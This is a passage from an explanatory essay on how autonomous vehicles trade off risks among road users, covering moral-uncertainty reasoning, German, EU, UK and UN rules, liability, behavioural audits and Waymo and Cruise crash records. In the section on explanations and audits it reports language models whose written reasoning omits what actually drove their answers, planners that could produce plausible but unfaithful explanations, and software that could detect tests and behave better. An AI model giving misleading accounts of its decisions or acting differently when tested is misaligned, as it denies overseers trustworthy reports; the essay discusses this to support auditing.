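Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in the same year for one mandatory setting, because individual choice creates a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose everyone faces a risk of 4 per million when all AVs are impartial. A selfish setting lowers an owner's risk by 1 per million, but if everyone else is selfish, the owner's risk rises by 3. Each owner is safer with a selfish setting whatever the others choose, but if they all choose it, everyone's risk is 6 per million. Self-interested people would therefore agree to a law that makes every AV minimise total harm. Geisslinger's simulations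 fit this pattern, since the selfish planner protected the AV slightly better than the ethical one but caused slightly more total harm.

The argument is convincing for people who are sometimes passengers and sometimes in the other car, but less so for someone who only walks or cycles. That person benefits from a ban on selfish settings but has no reason to accept minimizing total harm instead, since that can concentrate risk on cyclists. Gogoll and Müller thus give a good reason for a common setting but don't establish which one. The surveys in which people disliked laws requiring self-sacrifice also suggest that such a law would be harder to pass than the theory implies.

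A common limit can still leave owners some choice. An owner who wants the AV to wait longer behind cyclists mostly gives up their own time, so a regulator could allow that setting freely and forbid settings that shift risk to others. The case for personal settings is even weaker in driverless taxis, which belong to a company.

### Deciding under moral uncertainty

Disagreement can also exist within one person or team. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim asked in 2017 what programmers should do if they do not know which moral theory is right. Following the most likely theory ignores how much is at stake according to the others. Bhargava and Kim favour weighing each theory's verdict by how confident one is in it:

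expected moral cost of a = cr(T₁)·C₁(a) + cr(T₂)·C₂(a) + …

Here cr(T₁) is the degree of belief in theory T₁, and C₁(a) is how bad action a is according to that theory. Suppose a team is 80 per cent confident that only total risk matters and 20 per cent confident that only the highest individual risk does. The expected badness of the Wide overtake is 0.8 × 3.42 + 0.2 × 1.22 = 2.98, and that of the Close one is 0.8 × 3.06 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 3.05. The team should choose the Wide overtake, although the theory it considers far more likely favours the Close one, because the two overtakes differ much more in highest individual risk than in total risk.

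This calculation assumes that a unit of badness means the same in both theories, but nothing in either theory establishes this. If a unit in the second theory is only half as bad as one in the first, the calculated badness becomes 2.86 for the Wide overtake and 2.75 for the Close one, which reverses the choice. One proposed remedy is to rescale each theory so that its best and worst options are one unit apart. If the two overtakes are the only options, this favours the Close one by 0.8 to 0.2. But if waiting is also an option, the scales change and the Wide overtake ranks above the Close one. A theory that treats some act as infinitely wrong poses a further problem, because even a tiny degree of belief in it would outweigh everything else.

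The formula has the same form as the Munich planner's cost function, with degrees of belief in place of weights, so it also leaves open who should set the numbers. Being confident in a moral theory does not give an engineering team authority over the people its vehicles endanger. The approach is most useful when the theories agree. For example, waiting behind the cyclist minimises both total risk and the highest individual risk, so a team unsure which of those two theories is right can choose to wait without putting them on a common scale. This no longer holds once the delay is long enough to matter morally too.

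## What the law already fixes

Whoever sets an AV's weights has to stay within the law, and some governments have ruled out certain trade-offs between people. Most of these rules concern emergencies in which the AV will endanger someone whatever it does. Ordinary traffic law is more relevant than these rules to how an AV may overtake a cyclist.

### The German ethics code

The most detailed rules come from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which had no power to make law. The country's transport minister appointed the commission, whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. It published 20 rules in June 2017. According to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, the federal government adopted an action plan to implement them two months later.

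Rule 7 requires AVs to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. The ethics commission knew this could go wrong, for example if an AV hit a road tanker and caused an oil spill. It kept the rule because engineers can implement it and it should reduce harm in most cases.

Rule 9 deals with choices between people in unavoidable accidents:

- An AV must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
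- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

The ethics commission reconciles the ban on offsetting victims with the permission to reduce injuries by arguing that a programmer decides before anyone knows who the victims will be. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have used innocent passengers merely as a means of saving others. Programming an AV to minimise casualties is different if it lowers everyone's risk in advance, much as compulsory vaccination can be in everyone's interest although it harms a few people. The commission therefore allows such programming only if it reduces every road user's risk equally.

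This condition is hard to meet. In the invented example, switching a fleet from the Wide to the Close overtake lowers total harm from 3.42 to 3.06 per million. It lowers the passenger's risk by 1.16 and the oncoming driver's by 1.2, but raises the cyclist's by 2.0. Someone who is sometimes the cyclist, and otherwise equally often the passenger and the oncoming driver, is safer after the switch only if they are the cyclist in fewer than about 37 per cent of encounters. People who mainly cycle would be at greater risk, so the switch does not meet the condition.

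The members could not agree on what an AV should do when several people are already in immediate danger and the AV can only affect how many survive, and they recommended further study. They also rejected the idea that an AV's user has any duty to die for others.

### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

Germany turned part of this code into law in 2021. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the government's bill, was intended to take driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation. The resulting act added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. As enacted, it requires an AV to have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

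- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm is unavoidable and the AV can only choose what to harm, it considers the importance of each interest, such as life or property, and puts human life first.
- If the AV can only choose whose life to endanger, it applies no further weighting by personal characteristics.

Section 1e does not ban offsetting victims against one another or give special protection to uninvolved people, so a planner that minimised expected deaths would comply with its wording. That does not settle whether the German constitution allows such a planner to kill one person to save several. The ethics commission was more restrictive than the statute on this question.

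### The European Union

In 2020 an independent expert group advised the European Commission in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. In recommendation 5, the group asks developers and regulators to redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users. For example, AVs might behave differently around cyclists and pedestrians to give them the same level of protection as other road users. In recommendation 6, the group accepts that it may be impossible to regulate exactly what an AV does in an unavoidable crash. The experts would consider the AV's behaviour ethical if it results from continuously distributing risk in a way that improves safety and equality between categories of road users. Planners like the Munich one try to distribute risk this way, but the recommendation does not specify their weights.

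The binding rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs type approval, the official check a vehicle model must pass before it goes on sale. AVs must always give the highest priority to protecting human life. Three further rules cover emergencies. If a risk to someone's life is unavoidable, the AV must not weight people by personal characteristics. It must not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside. Its strategy for avoiding or mitigating a crash should also take road users' vulnerability into account, although this rule is worded with "should", which is weaker than the "shall" in the other two.

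The regulation also requires AVs to be free of unreasonable risk, which it defines as a higher *overall* risk to occupants and other road users than manually driven vehicles pose in comparable conditions. AVs could therefore meet this requirement while making one group less safe. The AVs in the invented city would meet it, for example, because they reduced total deaths even though more pedestrians died.

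These provisions come from the original 2022 text. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), took effect on 24 March 2026. It mainly adds rules for automated valet parking. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the amendment also removes the limit on how many vehicles with such systems a manufacturer can have approved.

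### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use when deciding whether to authorise an AV. The principles must aim to make AVs at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. This requirement sets a level of safety but doesn't specify how to distribute the remaining risk.

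The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles. Under Principle 6, AVs should minimise risk to their occupants and others, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under Principle 7, they should be considerate around people who are more at risk, including cyclists, children, older adults and disabled people.

The department's explanation of principle 6 is stricter than the principle. It states that improving overall safety should not put any group at greater risk, whereas the principle excludes only a disproportionate increase in risk. The AVs in the invented city increase pedestrian deaths by a fifth, so they fail the stricter standard but might meet the looser one. The department could resolve this by defining "disproportionate" and choosing the groups in advance. It has so far declined to set a numerical target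 for safety, partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet it.

The UK government's consultation on safety principles for automated vehicles closed on 9 September 2026 (CMS, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The government expects to have the full framework in place by late 2027 (summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses*, 2026).

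### International rules, the United States and China

A UN forum on vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, Regulation No. 185, on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of participating countries object.

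Like Britain, the UN uses a competent and careful human driver as its standard. Japan's delegate explained that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on a safety case, a manufacturer's structured argument that its AV is safe enough, according to session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to compare their AVs with a human driver, with no method presumed better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore use different comparisons and distribute risk differently. The UN's experts were still revising the guidance in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

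A parallel UN text, the global technical regulation, is meant for a group of countries that includes the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes its draft as requiring that an AV's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the AV aim to reduce the severity of collisions it can't avoid. Neither requirement determines whose injury to reduce when protecting one person puts another at greater risk.

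The experts are also debating who counts as a road user. In May 2026, a representative of the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). Some experts asked whether AVs would then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to discuss the proposal further in July.

In early 2026 the United States had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems. The US Department of Transportation invited views on the UN draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment*, but Sidley expects that the country will almost certainly not adopt the text as law. In 2016 the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, asked manufacturers to address ethical conflicts openly and with public input, but it left this request out of its 2017 guidance.

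China's delegate told the UN group in January 2026 that the country was writing a national rule based on the draft global regulation, with more detailed provisions. Under China's existing Road Traffic Safety Law, a motorist who is not at fault may still have to pay up to 10 per cent of an injured pedestrian's or cyclist's losses. This liability gives companies a financial reason to protect people outside the vehicle, but the law doesn't specify how much weight a planner should give to the risk they face.

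The international standard ISO 39003, published in 2023, gives voluntary guidance on the ethics of AV safety. It lists matters that designers should consider but does not prescribe the outcome of a decision or a method for reaching it. A company could follow the standard and still choose any of the three trajectories.

### Age, number, vulnerability and fault

The German and EU bans on personal characteristics leave room for other distinctions between road users.

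| Text | Personal characteristics | Number of people | Vulnerability | Involvement or fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics code | Banned in unavoidable accidents | Reducing injuries may be justifiable | As little risk as possible to vulnerable road users | No sacrifice of uninvolved people |
| Section 1e | Banned when a danger to life is unavoidable | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
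| EU regulation | Banned when a risk to life is unavoidable | No specific rule | Should count in emergencies | No specific rule |
| Draft British principles | Extra consideration for children, older and disabled people | No specific rule | Extra consideration for those most at risk | No specific rule |

The formula for a weighted total of everyone's risks shows what a ban on weighting by age covers:

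total cost = w₁·p₁·H₁ + w₂·p₂·H₂ + … + wₙ·pₙ·Hₙ

Here wᵢ is the weight on person i's risk, pᵢ the probability of hitting them and Hᵢ the harm a collision would do them. The ban means wᵢ must not depend on age. The number of people still affects the total when all weights are equal, because each person adds a term. A cyclist's lack of a protective shell raises Hᵢ. A planner that reduces someone's weight for breaking a rule does change wᵢ, but because of what the person did rather than who they are.

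Age could still affect the decision through H. Suppose an AV has to hit one of two pedestrians at the same speed, and its injury model gives a harm of 0.6 for a 75-year-old and 0.4 for a 30-year-old. With equal weights, the AV hits the 30-year-old because of age. This is hard to reconcile with a rule against any weighting by personal characteristics, although a manufacturer could call it a neutral estimate of harm. The Munich planner avoids the problem by using one injury curve for all pedestrians and cyclists.

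The draft British principles encourage AVs to take more care in ordinary driving based on people's age. The European ban appears among the rules for emergencies, so it should not prevent an AV from slowing down near a school. But regulators should say so explicitly, because almost every manoeuvre carries some unavoidable risk to someone's life.

The EU regulation is less clear about fault. Running a red light is behaviour, not a personal characteristic, so the regulation does not expressly prevent a planner from giving less weight to the risk to someone who does it. However, the manufacturer would still have to show that the planner gave human life the highest priority and took the person's vulnerability into account.

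### The rules applied to the overtake

No law written for AVs determines whether a vehicle should make the Wide or the Close overtake. Even if the European ban on putting passengers first applied to ordinary driving, it would rule out favouring passengers as a reason for the Close overtake but not the manoeuvre itself, which a planner that counts everyone's risk equally also selects. The rule on vulnerability doesn't settle the choice either. The planner's harm estimate of 0.5 for the cyclist already reflects vulnerability, and the regulation doesn't specify whether to add a further weight, which could change the choice.

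The German ethics code comes closer to an answer. Rule 5 calls for AVs to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, which ranks waiting first, the Wide overtake second and the Close one third. But the code is not binding, and Rule 5 does not cover the oncoming driver. The rule on uninvolved people doesn't help much, because the code does not specify whether a cyclist or an oncoming driver counts as uninvolved. Both take part in traffic, but neither gains from the overtake.

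Taken literally, the European duty to give human life the highest priority would make the AV wait behind the cyclist indefinitely. The same list also includes a duty to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic, so it presumably allows some risk for the sake of progress. It doesn't specify a limit on that risk or how many seconds the AV should wait.

Ordinary traffic law is much more specific. Drivers in Germany must leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist in a town and 2 metres elsewhere, and the EU regulation requires AVs to obey local traffic rules. If the Close overtake leaves 1.1 metres, as in the earlier collision calculation, it is illegal in Germany. The Wide overtake is legal only if the AV can see that it will not hinder oncoming traffic.

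Britain's Highway Code advises drivers to leave 1.5 metres when passing cyclists at up to 30 mph and more at higher speeds, and the draft principles would have AVs follow the code. California sets a minimum of three feet, about 0.9 metres, but requires drivers to change lanes where practicable. The same planner could therefore have to reject a 1.1-metre gap in Berlin but be allowed to use it on some roads in Los Angeles. Once the planner meets the local minimum, it can again weigh any further reduction in the cyclist's risk against travel time.

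### When the law and the majority disagree

Section 1e and the EU regulation forbid sparing the young rather than the old, which most players of the Moral Machine chose to do. Defenders of that choice can point out that saving a 20-year-old usually preserves several times as many years of life as saving an 80-year-old. They can also argue that age differs from gender or race because every old person was once young, so a rule that favoured the young could treat people equally over a whole lifetime. A government that overrides a widely shared preference also risks losing public trust.

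One reply is that people who are already old when the rule begins would be disadvantaged by it without ever having benefited from it. A more basic objection is that the state should not treat one innocent person's life as worth less than another's, however many people approve. This objection carries particular weight in German law because the constitution protects human dignity. Survey support for the rule is also weaker than it looks, since most people chose equal treatment of young and old when researchers offered that option.

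The ban seems the better policy for driving. It would sacrifice few years of life, because an AV will rarely have to choose between two people whose ages it knows, and it spares older people from sharing the road with vehicles programmed to give their lives less weight. These reasons do not rule out using age to distribute a benefit rather than a risk, as the US lung score does when it gives children extra points.

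### Liability for a written trade-off

A company that records its trade-offs also creates evidence against itself. If it chooses the Wide overtake, its files may contain a forecast of about 40 head-on collisions per ten million manoeuvres, which an injured driver's lawyer could cite in court. If it chooses the Close overtake, a cyclist's lawyer could cite the forecast of about 60 collisions with cyclists. Waiting exposes the company to less liability, so fear of being sued could make AVs more cautious than the public wants.

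A victim's compensation often does not depend on such a document. In Germany a vehicle's keeper is generally liable for injuries even without fault, and in Britain the insurer normally pays the victim first and can later claim from whoever was responsible. The document matters more when a victim or an insurer makes a claim against the manufacturer.

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted ordinary product liability to apply to manufacturers. It compared AVs to airbags. A death caused by an airbag that inflates wrongly remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to minimise the risk. On this view, a written trade-off could help the manufacturer by showing that it compared the alternatives and had good reasons for its choice.

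A new EU product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes it harder for manufacturers to benefit from secrecy. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and may presume the product is defective if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. A file showing that passengers' lives were given double weight in emergencies would therefore be very damaging, while equal weights would at least prove compliance with that rule.

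American companies have more reason to worry about how a jury will react. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford over a fire in a Pinto and criticised the company for weighing human lives against profits. In a 2000 experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi, mock jurors tended to punish a company more if it had carried out a cost-benefit analysis, and using a higher value for life did not protect it. Yet American courts often judge a design by much the same analysis, comparing its risks with the cost and usefulness of an alternative.

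These cases make it plausible that liability discourages explicit trade-offs, but they do not show that AV companies have avoided explicit trade-offs for this reason. A company could instead train a neural network on human driving, without writing down how much weight to give each risk. A victim's lawyer could still look for the trade-off by testing the software, but that would be more expensive than reading it in a file.

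Regulators could reduce this incentive by setting the weights or limits themselves. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. That defence would cover a passing distance or risk limit that the law prescribed, but not a weight that the law left the manufacturer to choose.

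## Making the trade-offs visible and checking them

A company's written trade-offs matter to the people who share the road with its AVs as well as to lawyers. An outsider may want to know which values the company claims to follow, why one AV acted as it did, or how a whole fleet treats different people over many trips. The answer to one of these questions can mislead people about the others. For example, an AV may follow the company's published ranking of values in every decision and still hit cyclists needlessly often because its cameras detect them late.

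### What a company can publish

A company whose planner uses explicit weights, limits or rankings can publish them, as OPTN does for lung allocation. But these mean little without the model that estimates the risks. If the model predicts a slightly narrower range of positions for a cyclist, a close pass looks much safer. A company could therefore allow closer passes by adjusting its predictions, without changing its published limit. It should also publish its harm curves, how it checks its predictions, and whether each limit applies to the average or the worst cases.

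The published values must also match the ones in the software. Hajieghrary and colleagues disclosed that their planner did not fully follow the ranking they scored it with, but a company might not disclose a mismatch. A regulator could check for one by keeping a copy of every software release and comparing it with the published values.

### The reason for one decision

A planner with ranked limits can produce a short record of each decision. Suppose the limits in the overtaking example are 1.0 per million for the cyclist and 2.4 for the people in the two cars combined. The record would be:

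- Wide overtake: rejected because the occupants' risk of 2.42 exceeded their limit of 2.4
- Close overtake: rejected because the cyclist's risk of 3.0 exceeded the limit of 1.0
- Wait: selected because it met both limits, at a cost of 20 seconds

An investigator can check each line of the record against the vehicle's data and work out what would have changed the decision. The record also shows how close the AV came to choosing the Wide overtake.

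Wongpiromsarn proved that one can always justify a rulebook's choice in a similar way, by citing a rule of no lower rank on which a rejected alternative could do worse.

Such a justification can be true but misleading. In Wongpiromsarn's pedestrian example, the planner's gentle slowing can be justified by the milder impact on someone who steps into the road regardless. This leaves out that slowing down also makes someone more likely to step out. A fair explanation would also state that the designer chose to judge collisions by the worst case, and that judging them by the average would count against slowing down gently.

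The record also depends on what the AV perceived. If the AV failed to detect the cyclist, it would accurately record its own estimate that the Close overtake endangered nobody.

### Explanations from learned planners

A neural network that learned to drive from recordings contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, but none of them is the weight on a cyclist's risk. The trade-off results from all of them together and may vary from scene to scene, so the company that built the network can't look it up. The company can still publish its reward function, how it selected its training data, and its test results.

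Some learned planners also write an explanation before they produce a trajectory. This text can help engineers find mistakes, for instance if an AV reports that it is stopping for a pedestrian who is actually a picture on a bus. But it does not establish why the AV acted. Alpamayo-R1 was trained with a reward for explanations that match the trajectory, and a network could earn that reward by writing a plausible reason for a manoeuvre it would have made anyway. Even an accurate explanation, such as "slowing for the cyclist", does not show how much delay the AV would accept for the cyclist's safety.

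Experiments on language models show that a convincing explanation is weak evidence of what caused a decision. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In the same year, Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues tested 12 models on questions about driving scenes. The models often gave plausible answers even when the images were degraded or missing, apparently relying on general knowledge and cues in the questions. These experiments used older models and did not involve control of a vehicle, so they do not show how often a current driving model's explanations are wrong.

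A developer can test an AV's explanation of its behavior by removing the supposed cause. If the explanation for waiting is an oncoming car, the developer can delete that car from the simulated scene. If the AV still waits, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. The developer can also change the explanation's text while keeping the scene the same, to test whether the text affects the trajectory.

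### How to audit behaviour

A behavioural audit measures what an AV does without relying on its explanations, so it works for explicit and learned planners alike. For the overtaking example, it could have five steps:

1. Run the AV's actual software in a simulation of the scene.
2. Change one factor, such as the cyclist's age or the number of people in the oncoming car, and keep everything else the same.
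3. Repeat each version many times with slightly different starting positions, so that chance does not explain the result.
4. Record the AV's speed, the gap it leaves and how long it waits.
5. Convert these changes into risk with an independent model and calculate the implied exchange rate.

Suppose an AV waits behind an adult cyclist if the delay is under 40 seconds and otherwise makes the Close overtake. By the earlier calculation, it treats one unit of harm as equal to about 4,360 hours of delay. If it waits up to 56 seconds behind a child in the same position, the figure rises to about 6,100 hours. An auditor using the same risk model for both cyclists would conclude that the AV gives the child's safety about 1.4 times as much weight as the adult's.

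But the AV may instead predict that children swerve more often. An auditor can partly separate values from beliefs by changing how many people a crash would hurt without changing how likely it is, for example by putting four visible people in the oncoming car instead of one. If the AV then makes the Wide overtake less often, it is probably taking the number of people into account. If nothing changes, it either ignores the number or can't detect it.

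Small differences in the gap can matter. If the cyclist's predicted position has a standard deviation of 25 centimetres, increasing the gap from 1.10 to 1.15 metres lowers the calculated collision probability from about 5 to 2 per million. If the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, an auditor needs about 250 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a 5-centimetre difference. Doing that many runs is easy in simulation but slow on a test track.

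Researchers have used similar methods on human drivers, as in the Portland crosswalk study, which compared how drivers treated Black and white pedestrians. In 2007 the psychologist Ian Walker measured more than 2,000 overtakes with a sensor on his bicycle and found that drivers passed about 8.5 centimetres closer when he wore a helmet. Jake Olivier and Scott Walter reanalysed his data in 2013 and found no link between helmets and passes closer than one metre. The conclusion depends on whether one looks at average gaps or only at dangerous ones, so an AV audit should report both.

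Tolksdorf and colleagues did part of such an audit on their own planner by changing only how well other drivers could predict the AV and comparing how it merged. Auditing a commercial AV is harder because outsiders need the company's software, and simulated cyclists may not be realistic enough for its perception system. A company could also program its software to recognise a test and behave better, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines, so regulators also need some unannounced tests on real roads.

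### What the crash data show

On 24 September 2026 Waymo released crash data covering 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June. Waymo reports that its vehicles had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death, than human drivers in the same areas.

The most detailed independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. It examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police.

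The table shows both sets of results for people outside cars. The ranges for Waymo's reductions are calculated from the crash counts alone, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

| Crashes involving | Injury crashes expected with human drivers | Injury crashes with Waymo | Reduction (95% range) | Teoh and colleagues: Waymo's rate as a multiple of the human rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
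| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% (84 to 97) | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% (74 to 94) | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% (63 to 92) | 0.40 (0.06 to 2.81) |

The second result for cyclists, which appears to contradict the first, is based on only three crashes. Its range runs from 62 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many. Waymo's newer data give much better evidence that injury crashes with cyclists have fallen. The ranges for pedestrians and cyclists overlap, so these data do not show that pedestrians have benefited more.

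The main difficulty in such comparisons is that companies must report minor bumps that human drivers usually don't. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving various companies' AVs and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo vehicles. Waymo instead focuses on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report, and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most.

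These choices greatly affect the absolute rates. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49. Yet their estimated reductions are almost the same, at 82 and 81 per cent. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's estimate is still about 74 per cent. There is therefore good evidence that Waymo's vehicles are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the cities studied.

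Teoh and colleagues warn that an AV is not necessarily safe just because it has a lower crash rate than the average human driver. The result may not apply to new cities or other companies. They could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo published enough mileage data. Waymo's vehicles have not yet driven enough miles for a comparison of deaths.

### Why fewer crashes do not show who bears the risk

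Both overtakes in the invented example cause six collisions per million, so a total would not show which one a fleet had been making. Separate totals for cyclists and drivers would help but would still not show the trade-off. If human drivers hit 10 cyclists per million overtakes, the operator of a fleet that always made the Close overtake could report 40 per cent fewer collisions with cyclists, although the Wide overtake would have reduced them by 80 per cent.

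Waymo counts each crash once, by the most serious injury to anyone involved, so a crash that bruises a passenger and breaks a cyclist's leg counts as one injury crash. The federal reports Waymo uses give only the highest severity, not the number of people injured, so outsiders can't calculate a separate injury rate for passengers.

Waymo's airbag data roughly indicate how the benefit is divided between its own cars and other vehicles. An airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle 0.05 times per million miles, compared with 1.06 times for human-driven vehicles. Subtracting these figures from the rates for deployments in any vehicle gives the rates for crashes in which an airbag deployed only in someone else's vehicle, which were 0.24 for Waymo and 0.55 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore about 95 per cent lower than the human rate for deployments in its own vehicle, and about 56 per cent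 lower for deployments only in other vehicles.

This does not show that Waymo's planner favours its passengers. When one car runs into the back of another, the airbags often deploy only in the car behind, and Waymo vehicles are hit from behind far more often than they hit the vehicle in front. In the sample studied by Teoh and colleagues, the Waymo vehicle was the one hit from behind in 13 of its 15 rear-end crashes with one other vehicle. But the way an AV brakes can affect how often it is hit. Braking hard for a pedestrian protects the pedestrian but endangers the driver behind, and neither set of results measures that trade-off.

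Nearly half of the 64 Waymo vehicles had nobody inside when they crashed, which also makes the figures harder to interpret. Of the crashes involving empty vehicles, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent for occupied vehicles. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone involved, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the vehicle. That is a good defence of the overall reduction, but it does not show how safe each passenger is.

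### The collision with a child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the US transport accident investigators' preliminary findings. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and ran across the road in front of that car, from behind a large SUV. The Waymo vehicle was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but still hit her. The speed limit there was 25 mph, and a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

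The NTSB records that the girl reported minor injuries. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), the local police said first responders had examined her and reported no injuries. Even a count of injury crashes can therefore depend on whose account goes into the data.

Waymo states in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its vehicle slowed to under 6 mph before hitting the girl. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo has published work on such models since at least 2022, when *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduced a method for estimating how quickly an attentive driver responds to an imminent crash.

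If the model is right, the AV's faster response made the collision much milder. But the comparison starts with both vehicles in the same situation, so it does not test whether 17 mph was a sensible speed beside a queue of cars outside a school. Braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed:

(approach speed)² − (impact speed)² = constant

For the Waymo vehicle, the constant is 17² − 6² = 253. If the girl had appeared at the same distance ahead, the vehicle would have stopped in time from any speed below √253, or about 15.9 mph. For the modelled human, the constant is 17² − 14² = 93. If that driver had approached at 11 mph, they would have hit her at no more than the Waymo vehicle's 6 mph, even with the same slower response. These rough calculations suggest that the choice of approach speed mattered about as much as the response.

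The choice of approach speed also trades safety against time. The vehicle had just dropped off its passenger and was empty, so driving more slowly would have delayed only the next customer and any traffic behind. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the AV exercised appropriate caution, given that it was near a school at drop-off time with children around. This question is a better test than Waymo's comparison because it covers the choices the vehicle made before the girl appeared. NTSB had not yet determined the cause when it published its preliminary findings in March.

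### The Cruise crash and the missing facts

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of an AV operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The AV braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. In its recall report, Cruise said that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the AV moved out of traffic instead of staying where it was.

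Pulling over after a minor collision protects the people in other vehicles, so the rule is reasonable in most crashes. Here the software applied it without recognising that someone was under the car. An accurate explanation of the decision would have been that the AV pulled over because it had registered a side impact, so only the video and sensor data could reveal the error.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The case shows why regulators need the raw recording of a serious crash as well as the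 company's summary.

### Reporting duties and safety cases

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. A June 2025 amendment raised the threshold for property damage, which should remove many minor collisions from the data. But companies still don't have to report how far their AVs drive, and without mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate.

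The data need a lot of cleaning. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, because companies file several reports on the same crash. Nearly all the written descriptions had some text blacked out, a few of them entirely. The researchers want mandatory mileage figures by month and location, and the same injury scale that the police use. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) repeats the call for better federal monitoring.

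To show how risk is shared, the reports would also need to list each injured person separately, with the severity of the injury and whether they were walking, cycling or in a vehicle. Records of near misses would help too, because close passes are far more common than collisions. A regulator could use them to detect a change in how a fleet behaves around cyclists long before there were enough crashes to show it.

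Crash reports come too late to prevent the crashes they describe, so some regulators also want a safety case before an AV enters service. The top-level claim in Waymo's safety case is that the AV poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo divides the hazards into categories, sets acceptance criteria for them, and has published some of those criteria.

A safety case could include claims about how risk is distributed, such as that the AV never passes a cyclist at a risk above a stated limit, or that no group is in more danger than with human drivers. The company would have to support each claim with audits and crash data, and state what result would make it withdraw the claim. The company writes the safety case and has an interest in its conclusion, so an independent assessor should be able to choose some of the tests. Penalties for dishonesty also help. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, for example,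 makes it a crime for companies to give false safety information or to withhold it.

### Can people exploit published rules?

Companies might object that people will take advantage of an AV whose rules they know. A pedestrian who is certain it will stop can step out in front of it, and a driver can cut into its lane. In 2018 the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball modelled encounters between pedestrians and AVs as a game of chicken and concluded that pedestrians could cross with impunity if AVs always gave way. Passengers would then have slower journeys, and drivers behind would face more sudden braking.

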